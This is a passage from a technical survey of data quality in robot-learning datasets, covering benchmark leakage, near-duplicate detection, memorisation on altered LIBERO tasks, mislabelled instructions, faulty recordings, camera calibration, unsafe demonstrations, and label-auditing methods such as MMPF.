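*ABot-ER* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of test data found in a training pool. ABot-ER is an embodied reasoning model that answers questions about a scene, plans a robot's steps and points to places in an image, while other software controls the robot's movements. Its training data therefore consists largely of questions, plans and image coordinates, so the audit is evidence about robot data more broadly than just teleoperation.

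The team first removes exact duplicates within each source. It then compares hashes (short fingerprints computed from the images or videos and the questions) across sources, which catches an annotation set that appears under two source names. Finally, it sets aside records with different answers to the same question about the same image and decides which to keep. The team does not report how many records each check removed.

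There are separate checks for leaked instructions, trajectories and test environments. A source can be flagged even if it contains no test answers, for example if it covers every test environment and teaches the model the object identifiers used there.

The leak came to light because of a suspicious score. In the third development round, the model scored 100 on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator. Its results on two related planning benchmarks had not improved comparably, so the team investigated and found two unrelated faults:

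- The program had written its summary when only 12 of the 300 test episodes were finished. All 12 happened to be successes, and a later program reused the summary. Over all 300 episodes the score was 27.
- An old pool of planning data contained official EB-ALFRED test trajectories, including the test's instructions and the paths to the images for each step.

The team discarded both scores because even the 27 came from a model trained on test data. It removed the three sources involved, quarantining 23,565 records, and restarted training from a model that had not been trained on those records. It also began requiring a complete set of test results before accepting a score.

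A low score is poor evidence that a test is free of leaked data. Without the reporting bug, the team would have seen a score of 27, which looks like an ordinary mediocre result, and might never have searched for the leak.

ABot-ER also limits repetition during training. In its question-answering data, no sample may appear more than four times, and all variants of one scene, episode or trial share a single budget. The same rule would stop RH20T's six views from getting six times the weight.

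### Finding copies that hashes miss

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. XinxuanLuM's copy has the same joint positions and actions as the version it came from, but new video files, so only a hash of an episode's robot data would still match. Neither the data hash nor the video hash would match for RoboInter's version, because it also has a different frame rate and stores movements relative to the previous position.

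*KineWorld* compares its 2,500 episodes with a separate test collection of 1,000 and reports no identical starting images or action sequences. This check rules out exact copies but not resized or resampled ones.

A better search would compare the movements themselves. Hu and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences even if one runs faster. They first convert actions to a common form, then calculate

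$$D(i,j)=c(x_i,y_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j-1),\,D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1)\}$$

Here $c(x_i,y_j)$ is the difference between step $i$ of one recording and step $j$ of the other, and $D(i,j)$ is the smallest total difference up to that pair of steps. Dividing the final total by the number of matched pairs makes long and short recordings comparable.

Suppose a gripper rises through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, and a copy of the recording keeps only 0, 2 and 4. The best match pairs 0, 2 and 4 with themselves and pairs 1 and 3 with a neighbouring position, for an average difference of 0.4 centimetres. If the second recording instead showed the gripper going down through 0, −2 and −4, the average would be 3.2 centimetres. Real trajectories have more dimensions, and Hu and colleagues give changes in the gripper's opening 100 times the weight of position, so the moments of grasping and release dominate the comparison.

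This method was designed to save annotation work and would need changes to detect copies. It reduced the 972,247 trajectories to 47,159, but most of those it left out were presumably similar demonstrations, not copies. It also compares trajectories only within a task, typically 100 to 200 at a time, so a copy relabelled with a new instruction could end up under another task and never be compared with the original. Comparing every pair of trajectories would take about 470 billion comparisons, so a search for copies would first have to narrow the candidates, perhaps by duration and starting position.

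Hu and colleagues keep two or three good examples from each cluster of similar movements, preferring those near its centre. Two views of one recording are equally near the centre, so both might be kept even when they fall in the same cluster. A copy detector would need a much stricter threshold, and somebody should compare the images before deleting anything, because a skilled operator can repeat a simple task almost exactly.

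### What happens when LIBERO tasks change

Policies tested on LIBERO usually face the same tasks in training and testing, so a search for copies would not settle what a high score means. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that even the objects' starting positions differ imperceptibly between the two.

Zhou and colleagues altered the tasks and tested OpenVLA and two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and the newer π0.5. All three had scored above 70% on the original benchmark. When they moved objects further, OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% on the suite that varies the goal, while π0.5 scored 38%. Changes to the objects' appearance, the wording or the background lowered scores less consistently, so the widely quoted drop to 0% does not apply to every alteration.

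Some of the failures look a lot like memorisation. In a task to put salad dressing in a basket, the policy reached for the usual spot even after the researchers had removed the bottle. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". These tests are slightly unfair, because nobody had trained the policy to do nothing when a request makes no sense.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more telling test by changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original object. On the suite that varies the objects, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well with no instruction as with one. It had apparently learned which movement belonged to which scene. If a scene always comes with the same instruction during training,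 a policy can learn the task without using the instruction.

*LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 task variants covering seven kinds of change, and researchers have used it to test newer policies. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to a frame that depends on what the robot sees. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one policy scored 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and 80.03% on the altered tasks, without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the seven kinds of change.

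| Policy | Camera moved | Robot starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, 2025 (Fei and colleagues) | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 2025 (Fei and colleagues) | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, May 2026 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | 98.3 |
| *RoboSeed*, October 2026 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| *ΔWAM*, October 2026 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 |

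π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1% on the original LIBERO benchmark, which did not reveal the large difference between them. Newer policies perform far better when the starting position changes, but moving the camera still causes problems. *ΔWAM* also reaches only 58.4% when objects are rearranged or added.

A drop in performance after a camera change is weaker evidence of memorisation than the tomato sauce test, because a policy trained on only one view of the table may have learned the task and still misjudge distances from another angle. Fei and colleagues found that a wrist camera helps, since it moves with the gripper and keeps a similar view of the object.

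The altered tasks can leak into training too. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual rule as training only on standard LIBERO demonstrations. But LIBERO-Plus also includes 14,347 training episodes, according to *Libra-VLA* (2026), and a policy trained on those has practised the kinds of change in the test. *ΔWAM* reports training its policy on "the official demonstrations", which could mean either set. *LIBERO-MOR* (November 2026), a newer benchmark, compares each policy's score on altered tasks with its score on unaltered ones. This separates robustness from general skill, but readers still need to know which demonstrations the policy trained on.

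## Wrong labels, faulty recordings and unsafe demonstrations

Some of the policies in the LIBERO experiments ignored their instructions, so wrong instructions would have done them little harm. But a robot that has to follow new requests in an unfamiliar kitchen needs training data with instructions that match the movements, intact recordings, and demonstrations that are safe to copy. Researchers have counted some of the wrong labels and faulty recordings in public datasets, but nobody appears to have counted the unsafe demonstrations.

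### Missing and vague instructions

Hugging Face found LeRobot datasets whose task descriptions were empty, too short to identify a task ("Hold", "Up") or meaningless ("task desc"), but it does not report how many. If one hobbyist writes "Hold" for lifting a cup and another writes it for pressing down a sponge, a policy receives the same instruction for two different movements and has to infer the task from the images.

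Hugging Face's checklist advises contributors to write instructions of 25 to 50 characters and avoid names like "demo2". LeRobot's own sample instruction, "Grab the black cube", has 19 characters, so a program that enforced the minimum would reject some clear instructions along with the bad ones.

Shukor and colleagues had the same problem with SmolVLA's training data, which came from 481 community datasets. They rewrote the instructions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small vision-language model. For each dataset, they gave it representative frames and the original instruction and asked for one short sentence describing the action. They don't report how many instructions changed or how many of the new ones were correct.

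Rewriting instructions with a model makes the remaining errors harder to find. A program can search for empty fields, but it can't easily tell a fluent wrong instruction from a correct one. For example, a model that sees only a few frames of a gripper above a cup may not be able to tell whether the robot is picking the cup up or putting it down. Anyone who rewrites instructions should keep the originals and mark the new ones as machine-written. Hugging Face also thinks a description from the dataset's author is better than one from a model.

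DROID's first training version had instructions for only some of its episodes. The team later released a file with three wordings of the instruction for most successful episodes. DROID's page for this file gives its coverage in one place as over 95% of 75,000 successful episodes, and in another as 75,000 episodes, or 95% of the successful ones. These differ by up to about 4,000 episodes. Comparing the three wordings would be an easy way to estimate how often people disagree about what a video shows.

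### What the ProcVLM audit measured

In *ProcVLM*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked model-written labels on a much larger scale. To train a model that estimates how far a robot has progressed through a task, they generated step-by-step labels for about 400,000 trajectories. They reviewed 92,465 of them by hand, and 45,716 (49.44%) passed.

To produce the labels, a large vision-language model first used the video and the task instruction to divide the task into steps such as "Grasp the red block". In response to a second request, it identified the frames where each step started and finished. Reviewers passed a trajectory only if every step description was correct and every boundary was within one second of the right moment. The prompt had allowed the model to mark starts slightly early and ends slightly late, which left less of that second for other errors.

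This rule is hard on long tasks. If each step has a probability $q$ of being entirely right, and errors are independent, a trajectory with $n$ steps passes with probability

$$P=q^n$$

If each step had a probability $q=0.9$ of being right, 66% of four-step trajectories would pass, but only 43% of eight-step ones. If every trajectory had four steps, a pass rate of 49.44% would mean that about 84% of the individual steps were right.

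The audit therefore does not show that half of all human labels are wrong. A trajectory with a perfect human instruction would fail if the model placed one boundary 1.5 seconds late, and one with a vague instruction could pass if the model inferred the steps from the video.

| Dataset | Reviewed | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 55,864 | 18,682 | 33.44% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 31,560 | 24,172 | 76.59% |
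| Table30 (real robots) | 2,962 | 1,286 | 43.42% |
| Others | 2,079 | 1,576 | 75.81% |

DROID makes up 60% of the reviewed trajectories and lowers the overall rate. Feng and colleagues report that missing or vague instructions commonly cause failures in DROID, while accumulated timing errors commonly cause them in the longer Table30 recordings. The DROID finding is the audit's most informative result about human labels, but they do not report how many failures missing or vague instructions caused. If their copy of DROID lacked the later instruction file, some of these failures came from using an outdated copy.

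The Open X-Embodiment row is also hard to interpret. The paper lists 19 source datasets under that name, with 22,136 trajectories in total, but the reviewers checked 31,560. The row probably includes trajectories from BridgeData V2 or Google's Fractal dataset, which the paper lists separately.

Feng and colleagues still used the broader set of labels for pre-training, because a trajectory with one bad boundary can be mostly right. They then refined the model on about 15,000 trajectories that had passed.

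### Faulty recordings

According to Hugging Face, some LeRobot episodes contain only one frame, so they show no movement to imitate. A program can find these by counting frames. Files that contributors deleted by hand cause more trouble, because the dataset's index may still list the missing episodes.

Traceplane, a company that sells data checks, found problems in all ten well-known robot datasets and tools it examined. It matched its findings to complaints users filed on GitHub. One part of Open X-Embodiment, "utokyo_saytap", reportedly contains nothing but black frames. Another, "berkeley_rpt", has one camera view, although its documentation lists three. The recording software for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, reportedly discards a demonstration without warning when the control rate drops below 42 steps per second. An auditor could spot the black frames at once, but could not tell from the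 finished ALOHA data how many demonstrations had been discarded.

Traceplane has an interest in finding faults, and its score of ten out of ten is less alarming than it sounds. The company counts gaps in documentation as problems, along with faults such as black videos, and does not estimate what share of episodes is faulty. Maintainers may also have fixed some of the problems since users reported them.

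Idle stretches are common in teleoperation because operators stop to think or line up the gripper. A policy that copies too many pauses may freeze, as OpenVLA did. DROID's maintainers published a file that selects the active parts of each episode. According to AlphaNeural, which hosts a copy of the dataset's description, the file keeps any run of at least 16 active steps (about one second) that has no pause of eight or more idle steps.

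Suppose an operator moves for two seconds, pauses for one, and then takes half a second to release a cup. The filter would keep the first two seconds and drop the pause and the release. It would remove a lot of dead time, but also a few short, deliberate movements. The file works only with version 1.0.1 of the dataset, because its step numbers could select the wrong parts of an episode in version 1.0.0.

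The encoders that measure joint angles can also be wrong, as AIRoA found with some of its robots. If a gripper is 70 centimetres from the shoulder, a one-degree error at the shoulder shifts the gripper's position by about 1.2 centimetres. AIRoA has not published how many robots were affected, and there seems to be no count for DROID or the LeRobot datasets.

### Camera calibration in DROID

People outside the DROID team have examined the dataset's camera calibration more than most of its other fields. Calibration includes a camera's position and direction relative to the robot (extrinsics) and optical properties such as focal length (intrinsics). The DROID team measured the extrinsics with printed markers while recording the data. The team now calls the original calibrations noisy and has released more accurate ones for 36,000 episodes, less than half of the dataset.

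*CtRNet-X* (2024) describes a direct test of DROID's calibration on ten randomly chosen episodes with 3,232 frames. The researchers used the calibration to draw the robot's outline where it should appear in each image, then divided the area it shared with the robot's actual outline by the total area the two outlines covered. A perfect match would score 1. DROID's own calibration scored 0.0186, so the outlines barely overlapped. The researchers' new estimate scored 0.8356.

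Ten episodes are too few to estimate an error rate for the dataset, and the researchers may have got a score that close to zero because they read the stored values in the wrong convention. Other teams have found many usable calibrations. *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame* (2025) reports only that DROID's values are "sometimes" wrong.

*Checkerboard No More* (2026) selected 100 camera views in which DROID's calibration fitted the images well, replacing 29 that had visible misalignment or large holes in the depth data. For 47 of the final views, a second team had published its own calibration, and the two versions differed by a median of 1.4 centimetres and 1.6 degrees. A 1.6-degree difference shifts a point one metre away by about 2.8 centimetres. Because the views were chosen for their good fit, the typical error across DROID is probably larger.

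*3DROID* (2026) describes three-dimensional reconstructions of DROID scenes. Its developers sampled 520 scenes and released 114 after a calibration check. The check probably explains most of the exclusions, but some scenes may have been left out for other reasons. Four of the released scenes still had all-zero camera intrinsics.

Camera calibration errors affect anyone who reconstructs a scene in three dimensions, converts movements to the camera's point of view or measures how close the robot came to a person. A policy that takes in raw images and outputs joint movements never uses the calibration, so it can learn from an episode whose recorded camera position is wrong.

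Several other datasets have no extrinsics to check. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) names BridgeData, RoboMIND and ABC (a dataset of two-armed recordings) and estimates the missing values for 45,345 demonstrations. For BridgeData and RoboMIND, it assumes that the camera stayed still throughout each recording session. If somebody bumped the camera during a session, later episodes in that session would have the wrong camera position.

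### Three ways a demonstration can be unsafe

An episode with a correct label and a flawless recording can still be dangerous to copy. Suppose an operator has to put a knife in a drawer while a colleague stands at the counter. Dropping the knife would be a failed attempt. The operator might also get the knife into the drawer after passing the blade close to the colleague's hand, or after hitting the cabinet with the robot arm hard enough to damage it, in which case the attempt is successful but unsafe.

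The remaining case is a harmful task performed well. If the instruction is "put the radio in the sink" when the radio is plugged in and the sink is full of water, a smooth and careful demonstration is the most dangerous kind to learn from. *ROBOSHACKLES* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that harm people directly, such as striking or cutting them, from tasks that create a hazard through fire, electricity, water or falling objects.

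A success label records whether the result matches the instruction. The dropped knife counts as a failure, but the near miss and the radio count as successes because the objects ended up in the instructed places. Deleting failed episodes would therefore leave both in the training data.

The recorded movement may not reveal the danger either, because the arm moves the same way whether the sink is full or dry. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that the same action can be safe or hazardous depending on the physical state of the scene.

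### How often a success is unsafe

The available counts come from trained policies, mostly in simulation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCasa*, a different team from OpenVLA's, ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy 600 times on six kitchen tasks that involved moving an object. Annotators watched each run for drops and collisions, while the simulator decided whether the task had succeeded. The team excluded 80 runs that were ambiguous or did not fit its categories and reported the other 520:

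| Outcome | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 358 | 41 | 399 |
| Failure | 79 | 42 | 121 |
| Total | 437 | 83 | 520 |

Keeping only the successful runs would have removed 42 unsafe runs and left 41 others. It would also have discarded 79 failures in which nothing dangerous happened. About 35% of the failures were unsafe, compared with 10% of the successes, so a failure label is a useful sign of danger but isn't reliable enough to filter out unsafe runs.

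The excluded runs matter because some contained more than one unsafe event. The overall rate would be 14% if none of the 80 were unsafe and 27% if all of them were. Two annotators split the tasks and never labelled the same run, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, replaced human judgement with measurements from the simulator. They marked a run as unsafe if, for example:

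- a contact force exceeded 200 newtons
- the robot moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres
- the robot tilted an object it was carrying by more than 15 degrees, on tasks that did not require tilting
- the arm touched itself

For fifteen policies that succeeded in over 90% of LIBERO runs, 18% to 28% of runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, the kitchen simulator that SafeCasa also uses, 38% to 56% of successes broke at least one rule. The rate for GR00T N1.5 was 55.8%, more than five times the 10% that SafeCasa's annotators found for the same policy. The two studies used different tasks, but much of the gap probably comes from how they define unsafe behaviour. A person watching a video is unlikely to notice that a bowl has moved 6 millimetres, and may not consider it dangerous.

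On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Fan and colleagues suggest that the task may require the contact, in which case the rule needs changing. They also warn that the simulator's force values are partly artefacts of how it calculates contact. In a small test on a real SO-101 arm, they used video to check two of their rule types and found that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

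*SafeManip* (2026) reports violations per opportunity as well as per run, because a robot at an empty table has nothing to knock over. The risk per opportunity was 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. On RoboCasa-365, runs with a collision or contact violation averaged 3 to 4.5 such violations, and a yes-or-no label for the whole episode would not record the repeats.

None of these figures is an estimate for human demonstrations. Operators can see a glass and steer around it, so they may well have fewer accidents than a policy. But they also hurry, get tired and experiment, as RoboCrowd's café visitors did.

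### Existing safety annotations

Most published safety labels describe events that researchers simulated, staged or generated. Safety labels can be detailed. In one SafeCasa record, a robot moves a pear from a cabinet to a counter and lets go too early. The record marks the task as a success but the episode as unsafe, lists "drop" as the hazard and early release as the cause, and gives frame 84 as a likely start of the problem.

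*WAtcher* (2026) bases its labels on what happens when a robot or simulator carries out a movement. One simulated task, cutting beside a person, has seven hazardous cases and fourteen safe ones. For tests on a real arm, the researchers altered parts of human demonstrations, ran them on the robot and had a person verify every label.

Researchers can physically stage only mild accidents. In *LiHRA* (2025), an actor and a robot perform a handover, a polishing task and a scene in which the person stands nearby. Each scenario has a safe version and one with a collision that the actor plays as an accident. Researchers can't ethically record a robot cutting somebody, so Yin and colleagues edited images from DROID to add hazards, then generated 7,200 videos of what might happen next and reviewed them by hand.

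Some datasets use ordinary demonstrations as their safe examples. Yin and colleagues paired 6,000 of their hazardous clips with 6,000 DROID demonstrations labelled as safe, and SafeCasa also uses human demonstrations from RoboCasa-365 this way. Neither paper describes checking those demonstrations for rough contact or near misses. If a few of them are unsafe, a model trained on the labels would learn to classify unsafe behaviour as safe.

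Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, created 5,000 simulated trajectories, 88.6% of which contain a violation. The rate is high because they designed the scenes to produce violations and counted any disturbance of an object the robot had to avoid. It can't be used to estimate how common such events are elsewhere.

### What policies learn from safe and unsafe examples

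In behavioural cloning, a demonstration that succeeds dangerously influences the policy as much as one that succeeds carefully. Policies do pick up habits that a success label doesn't record, such as grabbing several sweets at once in RoboCrowd. But apparently no controlled study has varied the share of unsafe human demonstrations and measured how often the resulting policy causes harm.

An unsafe policy is weak evidence of unsafe training data, because a policy can cause accidents that nobody demonstrated. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations without obstacles how to move a carrot. When the researchers put an obstacle in the way, the robot completed none of 20 trials without touching it. With software that checked its movements for collisions, it completed all 20. The demonstrations were harmless, but none showed how to go around an obstacle.

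The same problem arises with force. *PAC-ACT* (2026) reports sensor readings from three policies trained by behavioural cloning. ACT had a median peak force of 105.4 newtons, well above the safety threshold of 60 newtons. π0.5 exceeded the threshold in only 5.1% of readings, but did so at least once in 88% of its episodes. The researchers suggest that policies relying on vision alone have trouble correcting their force when contact differs from the demonstrations. Without knowing the forces in the demonstrations, we can't tell how much of this force the policies copied and how much they added.

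Tabbara and colleagues name three ways to make policies safer, including training on risky situations together with the right responses. They pursue a different one, a separate filter that checks a policy's actions while it runs. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) provides some support for training on such examples. Raising the number of safety demonstrations from 50 to 500 per task reduced collisions for OpenVLA-OFT. Its success rate and smoothness also improved, so collisions may have fallen partly because it became better at the tasks. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) sets out to test the more pessimistic hypothesis that cloning alone cannot teach safe behaviour around moving objects.

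Fan and colleagues provide the best evidence that safety labels add information that success labels lack. They collected 1,600 runs of the π0.5 policy in LIBERO and formed 607 pairs of runs that started from the same position. Both runs in each pair succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe run raised its average safety rate from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell slightly from 99.5% to 98.7%. Success labels could not have produced the safety gain because they were identical within each pair.

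When a task is harmful, the right action may be to do nothing. Yin and colleagues trained a policy called WoG to stay still in their hazardous scenes, which reduced its rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%. They counted almost any movement in these scenes as unsafe, including movement away from a person. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, so this measure needs to be paired with a test on ordinary tasks.

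### Signals needed for a first count

Most recordings in public datasets lack the information needed to count unsafe episodes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) contrasts LIBERO, where a program can read every contact from the simulator, with DROID, where it has to infer contact from joint readings. A joint may lag behind its command because the arm has hit a cabinet or because it is carrying something heavy.

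| Signal | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the wrist or joints | Hard impacts, crushing | Some tasks require force; short peaks can fall between readings |
| Contact between named objects | Collisions, knocked-over objects | Exact in simulation, usually inferred on real robots |
| Distance from robot or tool to a person | Near collisions | Needs depth, good calibration and a view of the person |
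| Object identity and state | Harmful tasks, such as a live appliance in water | May not be visible in the recording |

Simulation is the easiest place to start. LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 both include human demonstrations, which researchers could replay and check against the rules that Fan and colleagues used for policies. This would show whether the demonstrators broke the same rules, including on the drawer task where every successful policy did.

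Among real recordings, RH20T and AIRoA MoMa include force data. Auditors would need a separate force threshold for each task, because wiping a table requires pressure that would be alarming during a handover. The 60-newton limit in *PAC-ACT* and the 200-newton limit in *SafeVLA-Bench* would give very different counts. In Fan and colleagues' LIBERO runs, the typical stretch above the force limit lasted a single control step, so a dataset that stores only a few readings per second could miss many impacts. AIRoA kept 100 force readings per second for most episodes, but its quality filters removed failures and sudden jumps in joint position, so a count in the public release would probably understate the rate in the original recordings.

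Near misses do not show up in the force data. Counting them requires the distance to a person and a limit below which that distance counts as dangerous. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that its near-collision limit is a proxy, not an observed collision. The calibration errors in DROID would also matter, because an error of three centimetres is tolerable when checking whether someone stood within half a metre of the arm, but not when checking whether a blade came within two centimetres of a hand. In AIRoA's data, a search for near misses could sensibly start with the 8.6% of videos that contain blurred people.

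A single yes-or-no label would lose much of this information. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) separates success from safety, as SafeCasa does, and also records the accumulated penalty for violations and the time a robot spends at risk. An auditor could use these records to distinguish a brief touch from ten seconds of holding a blade near someone's arm.

Even without new sensors, reviewers could check a random sample of episodes for obvious collisions, dangerous tools and harmful tasks. If they watched 1,000 random DROID episodes and found no unsafe ones, they could be about 95% confident that the rate of visible hazards was below 0.3%, or roughly 230 of the dataset's 76,000 successful episodes. At half a minute per episode, the review would take one person a little over eight hours.

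## Methods for auditing labels and trajectories

Watching all of AIRoA MoMa 5k would take one person 5,025 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, so auditors need software to find the episodes worth watching. The least demanding programs apply fixed rules to one recording at a time. Others compare an episode with similar ones in the same dataset, and the most demanding ones train policies or run robots to estimate what each episode contributes.

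### Rules for a single recording

Zhao and colleagues run four kinds of check on the recordings that contributors upload to AXIS:

- **Structural:** the file has all required fields and metadata, and as many states as actions.
- **Numerical:** every value is a finite number within a normal range.
- **Physical:** the robot never moves further between two steps than it plausibly could.
- **Task:** the attempt passes the success checker.

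The task check works because the simulator tracks the position of every object. It could not run on recordings from a real kitchen unless somebody measured those positions.

Zhao and colleagues also alter the episodes that pass. They cut out moments when the joints barely move, smooth the motion and convert it to 20 steps per second. This lowered the average jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) by 81%, but it also made some demonstrations fail. When the team replayed the recordings, all the raw ones succeeded, compared with 91.4% after smoothing and 86.2% after the change of rate.

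In a separate test on 16 LIBERO tasks, the processed paths deviated from the originals by 4 centimetres on average, and by 25 centimetres in one task, placing a bowl on a plate. AXIS makes its training videos by replaying the stored positions of the robot and objects, not by carrying out the actions again. A video could therefore show a success that the smoothed actions would not reproduce. Running the success checker on the smoothed actions would find these cases.

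*UniWAM* (2026) trains a robot model on seven robot datasets and on videos of people, and checks whether different parts of a recording agree. One test calculates the position of the robot's hand from the arm's joint angles and geometry (forward kinematics) and compares it with the logged position. If the two differ, the cause may be a misread angle, a different definition of the hand's centre or the wrong frame of reference.

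The developers skip this test if the joint readings, the robot model or the meaning of the logged position is unclear. Poorly documented datasets are probably also the most likely to contain the errors it is meant to catch. The test can also miss the constant sensor offsets that AIRoA found. If a robot calculates its logged hand position from the same faulty joint sensors, the logged and recalculated positions share the same error and therefore match.

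Another test in *UniWAM* compares commands with the movements that followed. The software estimates the delay between the two signals, then measures how often they change in the same direction, and rejects episodes with too little agreement. This could detect a gripper whose commands and states use opposite codes, but not an entire dataset that codes its gripper the opposite way from the other datasets in a pool.

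Hobbyists can use Calibra, an open-source tool, to run automatic checks on LeRobot datasets. The tool's developer has published health scores for 30 public datasets, but the announcement, *Introducing Calibra*, gives no evidence that datasets with higher scores produce better policies.

### Finding a wrong instruction by comparison

A smooth, complete recording of someone putting down a bottle would pass these rules even if its instruction were "pick up the bottle". *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting this fault, multimodal probabilistic fusion (MMPF). It assumes that most labels in a dataset are right, so an episode labelled "place" that closely resembles the episodes labelled "pick" is probably mislabelled.

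MMPF measures this resemblance separately for each source of data, such as the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's own states and actions. A model first turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar recordings get similar lists. The team used an existing NVIDIA model for the videos. No comparable general-purpose model existed for robot states, so they trained a small one on the dataset being audited, without giving it the instructions.

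For each source $m$, MMPF then estimates how probable each task $y$ is:

1. **Neighbour vote.** The 30 most similar episodes vote for their own labels. A neighbour $j$ at distance $d_j$ has the weight $w_j=e^{-d_j/\sigma_m}$, so closer neighbours count for more:

$$p_m^{\text{vote}}(y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}[\text{label of } j=y]}{\sum_j w_j}$$

2. **Prototype distance.** The prototype $\mu_{y,m}$ is the average embedding of all episodes labelled $y$. A task is more probable if the episode's embedding $z_m$ is close to its prototype:

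$$p_m^{\text{proto}}(y)\propto e^{-\lVert z_m-\mu_{y,m}\rVert/\tau_m}$$

3. **Combination.** MMPF multiplies the two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives $p_m(y)$, which is high only if both estimates support the task.

4. **Reliability.** The entropy $H(p_m)=-\sum_y p_m(y)\log p_m(y)$ is largest when all $C$ tasks are equally probable. The reliability is 0 in that case and 1 when a single task has all the probability:

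$$r_m=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

5. **Weighted product.** The final estimate multiplies the sources together, with the reliabilities as exponents:

$$p(y)\propto\prod_m p_m(y)^{r_m}$$

If the most probable task differs from the label, MMPF flags the episode and suggests that task instead. The constants $\sigma_m$ and $\tau_m$ set how quickly a vote or a prototype loses influence with distance.

Suppose an episode has the label "place", and the only possible tasks are "pick" and "place". The head camera gives "pick" a probability of 0.9. Something blocks the wrist camera, so it gives each task 0.5. The head camera's entropy is 0.325 and $\log 2$ is 0.693, so its reliability is $1-0.325/0.693\approx0.53$. The wrist camera's reliability is 0. The fused probability of "pick" is

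$$\frac{0.9^{0.53}}{0.9^{0.53}+0.1^{0.53}}\approx0.76$$

MMPF therefore flags "place" as wrong. A plain average of the two cameras would have given 0.70, because it would have weighted the blocked camera the same as the clear one.

Entropy measures how decisive a source is, not whether it is right. If the wrist camera had instead given "place" a probability of 0.95, perhaps because the gripper looks much the same when grasping and releasing, its reliability would have been 0.71. The fused probability of "pick" would have dropped to 0.28, and the wrong label would have stayed.

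The neighbour vote can also fail when the same mistake affects many similar episodes. A LeRobot user who types the wrong task description before recording 50 episodes gives each of them 49 neighbours with the same error.

### How well MMPF works

Holk and colleagues tested MMPF on LIBERO and two real-robot datasets after deliberately changing 30% of the labels. They changed the LIBERO labels in two ways. One gave episodes that resembled another task that task's label, and the other changed labels within a group of similar episodes from each task.

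The reported F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of errors found, ranged from 89% to 100% on LIBERO. Whenever MMPF correctly flagged an episode, its suggested replacement was also right. Real annotation errors may be harder to find. The team used the same video embeddings to choose which labels to change and to detect the changes, and acknowledges that this helped MMPF's corrections.

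The errors in the real-robot datasets were random. In one of these datasets, which contained 2,980 demonstrations of moving bottles and mugs, MMPF found 99.2% of the wrong labels but only 30% of the episodes with a poor head-camera view. A stricter reliability threshold raised the latter share to 77.8%, while the share of flags that were correct fell only from 99.9% to 97.3%.

The team also removed the flagged episodes from LIBERO and trained SmolVLA on the rest. The table shows success rates in percent, with 95% intervals based on three training runs.

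| Test | Wrong labels left in | Flagged episodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7 (50.6 to 66.7) | 77.5 (71.8 to 83.2) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3 (58.3 to 82.4) | 76.7 (62.7 to 90.6) |
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0 (41.6 to 60.4) | 51.2 (39.9 to 62.4) |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2 (75.6 to 96.7) | 83.2 (78.6 to 87.8) |
| LIBERO-Object with a different object requested | 15.0 (6.0 to 24.0) | 30.9 (25.8 to 36.0) |

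The improvement was clear on LIBERO-Goal, where several goals share the same scene and the policy needs the instruction to choose between them. There was no gain on ordinary LIBERO-Object, probably because the scene alone identifies the task. When the scene stayed the same but the instruction named a different object, removing the flagged episodes doubled the success rate. However, confident learning, an older method that trains a classifier and flags labels to which it assigns low probability, did equally well on that test, with a success rate of 30.8%.

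Holk and colleagues do not report results for a policy trained on the original, correct labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage from the wrong labels MMPF repaired.

### Removing or relabelling

Holk and colleagues used a real robot to compare removing the flagged episodes with replacing their instructions with the suggested ones. The dataset had 1,260 demonstrations of focusing on, driving to, picking up and placing a mug or a piece of paper. They trained π0.5 on each version of the data and ran each policy 80 times.

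| Training data | Successes | Rate (95% interval) | Placing task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels left in | 59 of 80 | 73.8% (63 to 82) | 50% |
| Flagged episodes removed | 63 of 80 | 78.8% (69 to 86) | 40% |
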